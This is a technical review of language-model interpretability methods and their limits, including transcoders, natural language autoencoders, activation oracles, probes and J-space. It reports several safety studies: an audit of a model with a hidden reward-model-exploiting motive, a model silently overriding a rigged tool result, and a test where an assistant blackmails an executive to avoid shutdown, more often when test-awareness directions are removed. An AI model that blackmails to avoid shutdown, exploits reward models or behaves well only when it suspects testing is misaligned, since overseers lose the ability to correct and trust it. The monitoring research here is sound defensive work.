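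SAEs didn't reliably help the agent, whichever other tools it had. They had entries for individual biases, such as chocolate in recipes, but not for the idea that these were known biases of reward models. In an earlier study by Bricken and colleagues, agents did succeed with an SAE trained on data that included the fictional documents. This suggests that an SAE works best for concepts that are common in its training data, which seriously limits its use for finding something unexpected.

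Dictionaries seem more useful for checking a specific hypothesis. In another case, Claude Opus 4.6 was given an arithmetic problem to solve with a code tool. The answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. An *attribution graph*, which estimates how active features influence each other and the output, showed that features for "ends with 91" were active on the original question, before the tool ran. These features influenced Claude's final answer more than the feature for the tool's result did. This is good evidence that Claude had already worked out the answer, but it covers only one response, and the researchers already had a hypothesis to check.

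### Transcoders model what a layer does

An SAE describes the state of the stream at one point but doesn't show how an MLP turns one state into the next. Putting SAEs on both sides of the MLP doesn't solve this, according to *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024), because each SAE feature typically combines many neurons, each with its own nonlinear function. The path from one feature to another therefore runs through much of the layer, and its strength changes with the input.

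A *transcoder* replaces the MLP with a wider, sparser one. It takes the MLP's input $x$ and learns to predict the MLP's output:

$$f = \text{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x + b_{\text{enc}}), \qquad \widehat{\text{MLP}}(x) = W_{\text{dec}} f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The training objective is the same as an SAE's, except that the error is now $\lVert \text{MLP}(x) - \widehat{\text{MLP}}(x) \rVert^2$. If feature $i$ in an early layer writes along $d_i$, and feature $j$ in a later layer reads along $e_j$, then feature $i$ contributes

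$$f_i \,(e_j \cdot d_i)$$

to the input of feature $j$, leaving aside normalisation and any route through attention or other MLPs. The dot product is a virtual weight, and it's the same for every prompt. With a virtual weight of 0.4 and $f_i = 2$, for example, the contribution is 0.8.

With one transcoder per layer, a concept that several MLPs strengthen in turn appears as a chain of nearly identical features. A *cross-layer transcoder* lets a feature that reads the stream at layer $k$ write to the MLP output at that layer and every later one:

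$$\hat{y}_l = \sum_{k \le l} W_{\text{dec}}^{k \to l} f_k + b_l$$

One feature can then replace the whole chain, which makes attribution graphs much shorter. But the replacement may compute the right output differently from the real model. If the real model builds a concept in five small steps, a cross-layer transcoder may show one early feature producing it all at once, even when its prediction error is low.

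Attention needs different treatment because it moves information between tokens. In *Tracing Feature Circuits* (2026), LessWrong user nuppal describes replacing every attention and MLP layer in GPT-2 with transcoders. One pair learns sparse features for the queries and keys, usually about 10 to 20 per token, and is trained to reproduce each head's attention pattern. Separate transcoders handle the values and the MLP. This fills a gap in methods that take the model's attention patterns as given, but every replacement adds its own error.

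### Are the model's own neurons good enough?

SAEs and transcoders became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things. Several studies from late 2026 challenge that view of neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what each neuron writes to the stream as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds "John" in response to two seemingly unrelated questions, one about a password-cracking tool (John the Ripper) and one about the author of the fourth Gospel.

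In the cases Shone and Dunlap sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, but those neurons generally represented concepts related to the fact. This result is more hopeful than the one Google DeepMind's team got when it tried to explain how Pythia recalls athletes' sports.

Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) similarly find in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* that neurons are sparse and predictable and that short descriptions can capture what they do. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, their Goodfire colleague Cammarata goes further and argues that researchers misread the original evidence for superposition. Almost none of the neurons in the last layer of InceptionV1, an older image model, seemed interpretable, but 99% to 100% were after ordinary improvements to the architecture,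 with the same model size and training data. Cammarata calls the general argument a working hypothesis.

These results weaken the case for learning a new dictionary before studying an MLP, but they don't make SAEs redundant. Neurons account only for what MLPs write to the stream, which also contains the embedding and attention outputs. Even if each neuron represented one concept, the stream could still hold more features than it has dimensions, because a model has far more neurons than stream dimensions. Shone and Dunlap read the neurons' outputs with the J-lens, so their method may miss anything that doesn't correspond to a token.

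In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), the same researchers used neurons to detect harmful text. The neurons generally beat searches for keywords or similar passages but usually did worse than classifiers trained on labelled data. Labels also helped when Google DeepMind compared SAEs with probes. The neurons' output vectors steered the model about as well as trained methods did.

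### Describing an activation in words

Someone still has to work out what an SAE entry means. A *natural language autoencoder* (NLA) instead produces a description in ordinary text. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues introduced the method in May 2026, and Chalnev developed a similar one independently.

An NLA consists of two copies of the model under study. The first, the *verbaliser*, receives a prompt asking it to describe an activation. The activation itself takes the place of one token's embedding in that prompt. The second copy, the *reconstructor*, reads only the description. It keeps the layers up to the one where the activation came from, and a learned linear map (plus a constant) turns its last token's stream into a guess $\hat{h}$ at the original activation. Researchers measure success by the *fraction of variance explained*,

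$$\text{FVE} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \hat{h} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert h - \bar{h} \rVert^2}$$

where $\bar{h}$ is the average activation. Always guessing the average gives 0, and a perfect reconstruction gives 1.

Training has two stages. The first uses summaries, because a verbaliser that has never received a middle-layer activation as input produces nonsense. To make each summary, another Claude model reads a passage and lists what a language model would probably be "thinking about" at the end of it. The verbaliser learns to produce the summary from the activation, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. After this stage, the FVE is about 0.3 to 0.4.

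In the second stage, the verbaliser writes several descriptions of each activation, and reinforcement learning rewards the descriptions that let the reconstructor get closest to the original. A penalty limits how far the verbaliser's writing drifts, while the reconstructor learns to use the descriptions better. The final NLAs reached an FVE of 0.6 to 0.8, so their reconstructions still miss 20% to 40% of the variation. They also lose the activation's length, because the method first scales every activation to length 1.

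The NLA's main advantage is that researchers don't have to know what to look for, whereas a probe needs labels for a problem they have already identified. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian. The NLA's descriptions mentioned Russian long before the model wrote any, and even before the prompt contained any obvious hint. This led the researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in its original language.

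NLAs also helped with the hidden-motive audit where SAEs had failed. Agents with an NLA could identify the motive without searching the training data, and the descriptions sometimes named the fictional Oxford study. However, the verbaliser was a copy of the altered model, so its weights also contained knowledge of the study. It may have added that knowledge to a description when the activation contained only a hint. This hardly matters for the audit, because the information was correct and useful, but it is a serious problem when using a description to determine what a particular activation contains. An NLA at a later layer mentioned specific biases but not reward models, so the descriptions can't have come from the verbaliser's knowledge alone.

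### How much do the descriptions invent?

A describer has the same problem as a probe on a much larger scale, because a model with billions of parameters can easily do a task itself. A describer can also fill gaps with plausible details. For a text about Korean historical records, the NLA named a source that wasn't in the text.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had another model extract the descriptions' claims about the input text and check them against that text. A substantial share of the claims were false, and this share stayed roughly the same throughout training. Claims about general themes were more reliable than names or quotations, and claims that recurred at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim from a description harmed the reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to use for checking individual claims. These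 tests cover only claims about the text the model read, and nobody can check claims about what the model was "thinking" in the same way.

The two copies might also develop a private code, using words to mean something other than what a human reader would assume. To test for this, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their points or translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so they probably don't depend much on the exact wording or order.

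A later study, *How robust are natural language autoencoders* (2026), shows why this isn't enough. It trained NLAs for Qwen2.5-7B, but started some of them on deliberately wrong descriptions, such as calling a baking recipe a text about dogs. After reinforcement learning, these NLAs reconstructed activations nearly as accurately as those with a normal start, although 99.3% of their statements were implausible. So accurate reconstruction doesn't show that a description is true. Translating the descriptions might not expose the problem, since a reconstructor that has learned to map "dogs" to baking might well do the same with "chiens". Even in the NLAs with a normal start, the share of plausible statements fell from 21% to 7.6% during training.

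These figures come from a much smaller model than Opus 4.6, for which most claims were at least related to the text. An experiment with Opus 4.6 also suggests that its descriptions mostly use words in their ordinary sense. The researchers wrote a system prompt in which even numbers earned a reward, and the user asked for an odd number. Opus usually gave an even one. The researchers then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the NLA's description, turned both versions back into activations, and added the difference to the model's residual stream. Opus gave odd numbers more often than when they added a random vector instead. If the descriptions were in a private code, this edit would probably not have the effect that the English words suggest.

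A similar edit to a poem was less successful. Opus was about to rhyme "grab it" with "rabbit", and the researchers rewrote the description to be about a mouse. Adding the difference made Opus switch to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, but some of the lines made little sense. Replacing the stream with the reconstructed activation had no effect on the rhyme.

NLAs can miss things as well as invent them. In one safety test, Claude sometimes wrote in its response that it suspected it was being tested, but the NLA's descriptions of tokens right next to that remark didn't mention the suspicion. So when a description omits something, that is weak evidence that the stream doesn't contain it.

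*Fixing rewards for NLA to reduce confabulation* reports that a different reward for the verbaliser helps reduce its inventions, but the full paper is still in preparation.

### Asking questions about an activation

An *Activation Oracle*, which Karvonen and colleagues introduced in December 2025, receives a question along with the activation, such as what language the text is in or whether the model represents its situation as a likely test. It is trained on activations for which the answer is already known. One way to get them is to instruct a model to talk about quantum mechanics, record its activations in the conversation that follows, and write questions whose answers depend on that instruction. Karvonen and colleagues found that the oracle answers better if it is first trained on the more general task of reproducing the text that led up to an activation.

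Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained their own oracles and found two problems. Rewording a question could change the scores by 10% in either direction. The oracles also confidently invented answers. Asked to explain a response about bypassing electronic locks, one made up a story about a brand name meant to be easy to remember. Such inventions are harder to notice because the question gives the oracle a hint. If someone asks whether a model thinks the user is Russian, "yes" is an easy guess. An NLA receives no question, so it has no such hint when it mentions Russian. Their oracles learned question answering from one narrow dataset, so a broader one might reduce both problems.

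Starting from a trained NLA verbaliser worked better than starting from the unmodified model. Training the model first to reproduce earlier text was simpler, took less compute and often worked about as well. But after two or three million of these text-reproduction examples, some oracles in one test tried to reproduce the text instead of answering the question.

### Cost and use in monitoring

Reinforcement learning for an NLA on the 27-billion-parameter model Gemma 3 took a day and a half on 16 H100 chips, or 576 chip-hours. Running the NLA also takes a lot of compute, because each description has about 500 tokens. Describing every token of a 10,000-token transcript would take five million generated tokens, so researchers have to choose which tokens to describe. Running probes or SAEs on every token takes much less compute.

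In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that Anthropic's interpretability team is concerned that models' written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what they are doing. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. Partly because of this concern, the team has moved away from trying to explain networks completely and towards safety work that can pay off within 18 months. Lindsey adds that the concern makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy monitors that inspect a model's activations directly. Since describers invent details, they seem better suited to providing leads than to serving as the only safeguard. An investigator can test those leads with a probe, an attribution graph or a search of the training data.

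| Method | Input needed | Output | Cost | Main error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples | A score for one chosen property | Very low; one dot product per activation | Learns the task, or a shortcut, from the labels |
| SAE | Many unlabelled activations; assumes sparsity | A list of active entries that somebody must interpret | Costly to train, cheap to run | Misses, splits or merges features |
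| Transcoder | A layer's inputs and outputs; assumes sparsity | A sparse approximation of the layer's computation | Like an SAE, for every layer; more for cross-layer versions | Gets the right output by different steps |
| NLA | Two copies of the model and sample descriptions | Free text | Very high; about 500 generated tokens per activation | Invents specific details |
| Activation Oracle | One copy of the model and questions with known answers | An answer to a question | One fine-tuned model; a generated answer per question | Guesses from the question's wording |

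## Is what can be read also what the model uses?

Finding "French" in the residual stream could mean any of three things. The property may be *decodable*, meaning a researcher can predict it from the activations. It may be *steerable*, meaning changing the stream along its direction changes the output. Or the model's computation may *depend* on it, so that the output on ordinary text would differ without it.

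| Claim | Test | Controls |
|---|---|---|
| Decodable | Train a probe and test it on new examples | The same probe on random labels, or on a random subspace of equal rank |
| Steerable | Add the direction to the stream, or swap it for another | A random direction of equal length; the direction of an unrelated concept |
| The computation depends on it | Delete it, or patch in its value from another run | A random subspace of equal rank, with an edit of similar size; a different task of similar difficulty |

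Suppose the stream's first two coordinates are both 1 in French texts and 0 in English ones. A later layer uses the first to raise the logits of French words, but no layer reads the second. A probe on the second coordinate can tell French from English perfectly, even though deleting that coordinate wouldn't change the model's output.

Steering can change a prediction even if the model wasn't using the added direction. Adding the unembedding vector for "bonjour" to the final stream makes that word more likely on almost any text, so success doesn't show that French played any part in the original prediction. Deletion can also miss a coordinate that the model uses. If both coordinates are 1 and the later layer responds when *either* is 1, deleting one leaves the output unchanged, although the layer reads both.

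The usual way to delete a set of directions is

$$h' = h - UU^\top h$$

where the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors that span those directions. *Dissociating Decodability and Causal Use in Bracket-Sequence Transformers* (2026) repeats this with 2 to 64 directions that a probe has identified. Deleting too few may leave a copy of the property behind, while deleting too many removes unrelated information.

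### Decodable but unused

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) reports that a probe could read the property under study perfectly at all 32 layers of the vision-language model Chameleon-7B, but changing that property had its largest effect at layer 5. The probe's accuracy therefore didn't indicate which layer to intervene on.

Information can also go unused when a model makes a mistake. *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports that, in one task with about 50 candidate answers, a probe on the final layer found the right answer in 73.9% of the cases where the model gave a wrong one. Only normalisation and the unembedding follow that layer, so no later layer could have corrected the answer. However, the probe may itself have learned part of the task.

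Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, analysed a linear probe for truth in Gemma 2 9B. The model judged statements as true or false after an instruction to answer deceptively. The researchers ranked sparse autoencoder features by the weight the probe gave them and, separately, by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" was to them. Only about 12% of the top features were on both lists. Deleting 16 shared features flipped 13% of the answers, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting features that ranked highly only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random ones flipped 1%.

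Some of this gap comes from the method, which counted features as shared only if they ranked highly for their effect on the output. When Tiwari and colleagues chose the features on one half of the statements and tested them on the other, the gap narrowed to 12% against 8.5%. The more useful finding is that a probe's largest weights are a poor guide to what the model uses. The weights don't reflect how active each feature is, and a feature that is never active can't affect anything. Taking activity into account raised the share of flipped answers from 6.1% to 17.6% for the same number of features.

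Information may even be present in a form that later computation can't use. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (Liang, Jin and Pan, 2026) studied small *looped* transformers, which apply the same three blocks repeatedly, on a task that required following a chain of relations from one entity to the next. After the model uses a relation, the stream at that relation's token changes. Replacing the earlier "live" state with this "consumed" one cut accuracy at step 14 to 9.4%. Adding the average difference between live and consumed states restored it to 93.8%, while a random vector of the same length had no effect. The difference was an average over many examples, so it couldn't have specified which relation to apply. The consumed state must still have contained that information.

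### J-space

*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests whether the Jacobian lens's token directions have a special role in the model's computation.

There are more token directions than dimensions, so a combination of enough of them could produce any activation. *J-space* therefore contains only combinations of a few directions, usually at most 25, with nonnegative weights. Suppose a two-dimensional stream has the token directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (−0.6, −0.8), and J-space allows only one at a time. The J-space point closest to (3, 1) is (3, 0), leaving a remainder of (0, 1), which is another token's direction. Content outside J-space can therefore still be related to a token.

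In the first test, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had to think of an item from a category, such as a sport, and then name it. The researchers swapped the chosen item for another one:

$$h' = h + V(\sigma(c) - c), \qquad c = V^{+}h$$

The columns of $V$ are the lens vectors for the two items, $V^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, $c$ holds the stream's coordinates along the two vectors, and $\sigma$ exchanges those coordinates. If "soccer" has a coordinate of 3 and "rugby" has 0.5, the swap gives "soccer" 0.5 and "rugby" 3. The part of the stream perpendicular to both vectors stays the same. After this swap, the model named rugby instead of soccer.

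Another direction for "rugby" might have worked just as well as the lens vector. To test this, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens, by recording the stream after a request such as "Tell me about rugby" and subtracting the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 lens vectors, and a remainder. The J-space part held 6–7% of the variance, but swapping along it brought the new item into the model's top five outputs in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for the remainder and 88% for the lens vectors themselves.

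The edits all had the same length, which favours the J-space part. That part holds 6–7% of the variance, so it is naturally only about a quarter as long as the whole vector. The experiment therefore enlarged it about fourfold but hardly changed the length of the remainder. Length probably doesn't explain the result, though, because the remainder also did poorly in a related test, in which a concept was added to the stream and the model was asked whether it noticed an injected thought. Adding the remainder produced few correct reports, even at several times the strength.

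Even the remainder's 5% seems to work through J-space, since its effect fell to zero when Gurnee and colleagues held the relevant lens coordinates at their original values in every layer.

J-space has an advantage in naming a concept partly because the lens selects directions by their effect on output words. It would be more surprising if the model also used these directions for concepts that never appear in its output.

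### Swapping a step in the model's reasoning

To complete "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", a model has to identify the animal as a spider. Swapping the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant" changed Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. On 50 two-step questions, similar swaps produced the matching new answer in 54% of trials for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% for both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

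Gurnee and colleagues also repeated the split with probes for the unstated concept, built from other prompts that implied it. Across 90 questions, the J-space part changed the answer as intended in 61% of trials and the remainder in 28%. The remainder's rate fell to 6% when they held the concept's J-space coordinates fixed. The remainder therefore has some influence, apparently because later layers can turn some of it into J-space content. Because holding the coordinates fixed also keeps the original concept at full strength, the 6% result shows that the remainder rarely overrides J-space, but not that it would have no effect if J-space were empty.

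Nanda considers two simpler explanations for the swaps unlikely. In "The capital city of the country that makes champagne is", the vectors for "France" and "Paris" might be similar enough that swapping the country also swaps in part of the new answer. Or the model might add a general "Frenchness" to "capital city" without representing France as a separate step. In both cases, swapping the country should take effect at about the same depth as swapping the capital, but Gurnee and colleagues found that swaps of the intermediate concept took effect about 17% earlier than swaps of the answer. However, some prompts in a reproduction on Qwen 3.6 27B did respond about equally to the two swaps.

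Other examples are harder to explain by similarity. When Sonnet 4.5 was about to end a line of verse with "the coming fight", swapping "fight" for "light" early in the line produced "morning light", so the planned rhyme affected the word before it. In another prompt, the model had to repeat or switch its last choice, depending on whether the outcome had made it happy or sad. Swapping the lens vectors for those two strategies made it switch when it would have repeated, and vice versa.

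The swaps also fail often. The researchers replaced one country, month, animal or number with another in 16 kinds of question, such as a country's capital or language. The intended answer ranked first in only 76 of 192 trials. Doubling the strength of the swap raised this to 101. Most failures involved concepts whose lens vectors were weakly active before the swap, especially numbers. The model may not use those concepts in J-space, or it may represent them along directions that the lens misses.

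### When a reading has no effect

A model can use a concept that appears in the lens for one task and not for another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in its activations. The model then named the language as French, and when asked for a famous author in that language, it chose Victor Hugo instead of García Márquez. But it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish and could still detect a French sentence inserted into the text. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all these tasks, so its presence didn't show whether the model was using it.

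In other cases the lens doesn't show the concept at all. When the model continued a text with lines of fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, although the lens showed no numbers. When asked for the line's length, it answered 46, and the lens then showed numbers. Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties changed that answer to 65 but didn't move the line breaks.

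To test J-space as a whole, the researchers deleted the ten most active lens directions at every token over a range of layers, except those for words the model was about to say. Over the widest range, accuracy on two-step questions fell to nearly zero, while scores for sentiment classification and multiple-choice knowledge questions hardly changed. This suggests that the deletion didn't simply damage the model in general. The deletion affected maths problems less when the model could write out its working, perhaps because it could then store intermediate results in the text.

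Long generated answers are harder to interpret. In a test where an AI assistant could blackmail an executive to avoid shutdown, deleting directions for words like "fake" and "scenario" raised blackmail attempts from 0 to 13 out of 180. This might mean that the model had refrained from blackmail because it recognised the test. But the deletion also reduced how often the model *wrote* that it was being tested, from 71% to 3%. Nanda points out that whether such a word appears in the text can affect what the model does next.

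### Does J-space record who did what to whom?

Gurnee and colleagues left open whether J-space also records how concepts fit together. Dawlah and colleagues tested this with sentences in which, for example, a doctor treats a nurse or the other way round. At the end of each sentence, linear probes had to tell which role a noun had:

| What the probe reads | Qwen3.6-27B | Gemma-3-12B | Gemma-3-27B-IT |
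|---|---|---|---|
| Full stream | 98.9% | 97.5% | 97.8% |
| Remainder outside J-space | 98.4% | 94.9% | 97.4% |
| Random subspace of equal rank | 64.3% | 58.9% | 59.0% |
| J-space part | 58.7% | 57.3% | 57.4% |

J-space did no better than a random subspace of approximately the same rank. The match is approximate because J-space uses a different set of 16 vectors for each sentence, while the random subspace stays fixed. Probes that can multiply coordinates, which reading a tensor product would require, didn't improve the result.

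The high scores apply only to familiar pairs of nouns, since the probes at the end of the sentence fell below the 50% expected by chance on new pairs. At the noun itself they scored slightly higher, 59% to 64% on the full stream and 51% to 52% on J-space. But the random subspace scored 58% to 71% there and beat the full stream in Qwen, so with only three pairs of nouns, these small differences are hard to trust. The probes also don't show that the model uses the role information in the remainder, because the study didn't delete it.

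Dawlah and colleagues then tried steering with the fitted directions. In one set of sentences, the log-odds of answering "doctor" to "Who treated someone?" averaged 8.56 when the doctor was the agent and −1.69 when the doctor was the patient, a gap of 10.25. An edit that adds 1 to both numbers makes the model more likely to say "doctor" but leaves the gap unchanged, so it doesn't change how the model distinguishes the roles. The fitted directions had roughly this effect, changing the gap no more than directions for people who weren't in the sentence did.

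This is weak evidence against binding in J-space. The researchers fitted the main direction by averaging, over both roles, how the stream affects the choice between the two nouns. That may give a direction for saying "doctor" rather than for being the agent, and the formula does not confine it to J-space. Their check on the editing method also failed. Swapping the lens coordinates of the two nouns should have made the other noun more likely, but its probability rose by less than half a percentage point in all three models. This may be because they edited one token at one layer, whereas Gurnee and colleagues edited every token over many layers.

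Ablation gave a clearer result in one model, Gemma-3-27B-IT. Deleting the ten most active lens directions at the noun reduced its accuracy on roles from 99% to 74%, but it could still do the comparison task, matching a person to a profession. A random deletion of similar size did almost no damage specific to roles. Gemma-3-12B's accuracy on roles also fell, from 88% to 74%, but it got worse at the comparison task too. Qwen showed no damage specific to roles, and deleting lens directions at the end of the sentence had little effect in any model.

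The result for Gemma-3-27B-IT was similar with the R-lens, a Jacobian lens with an altered backward pass (Blank and colleagues, *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*). The R-lens directions still stand for tokens, not relations, so the agreement shows only that the result doesn't depend on one way of fitting the lens. It doesn't establish that J-space contains bound roles, because deletion removes everything along the ten directions, which may include role information that isn't part of any sparse combination of tokens.

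### What lies outside the output's directions?

A model may also need information that hardly affects the next token's logit directly. *Geometric and Behavioral Stratification in Transformer Residual Streams* (Guda, 2026) defines the *prediction direction* as the unembedding vector of the token a model is about to predict. Across ten instruction-tuned models, this direction was on average 84° to 87° from the main axes along which the stream varied between prompts.

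The angle is less striking than it sounds, because a random direction in a 4,096-dimensional stream is typically about 87° from a 12-dimensional subspace and 84° from a 40-dimensional one. The interventions are more informative. At an early layer, Guda preserved the prediction direction and up to 28 directions with the most variation, then scrambled the rest without changing its length. This changed the next-token probabilities by an average of 2.8 nats (a unit for the difference between two distributions), compared with 0.047 for halving the length of the same part.

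So the model needs content outside those few directions. This doesn't mean that each dimension is important, since the scrambled part contains thousands of them, as Guda acknowledges. The comparison between scrambling and halving is also uneven, because scrambling moves a vector by about 1.4 times its length, while halving moves it by only 0.5 times. Because the altered part makes up nearly all of the stream, the next normalisation also largely undoes the halving.

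A later experiment shows that content perpendicular to the prediction direction affects the output. About 70% of the way through the model, Guda rotated the stream within the 12 perpendicular directions that varied most, for every generated token. The first token changed in 64% of prompts. Rotating within the next 16 directions changed it in only 28%, and the text typically diverged after five or six tokens. Both rotations had more effect than a control rotation within 12 random dimensions. Neither of the first two rotations changed the stream's component along the prediction direction at that layer, so the changes in output must have come from how later layers used the rest of the stream.

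Guda leaves open how these directions relate to J-space. The prediction direction concerns only the next token, while J-space also includes concepts the model uses on the way to its answer. In the question about the animal that spins webs, the prediction direction is the one for "8", but the answer changed after a swap along the directions for "spider" and "ant".
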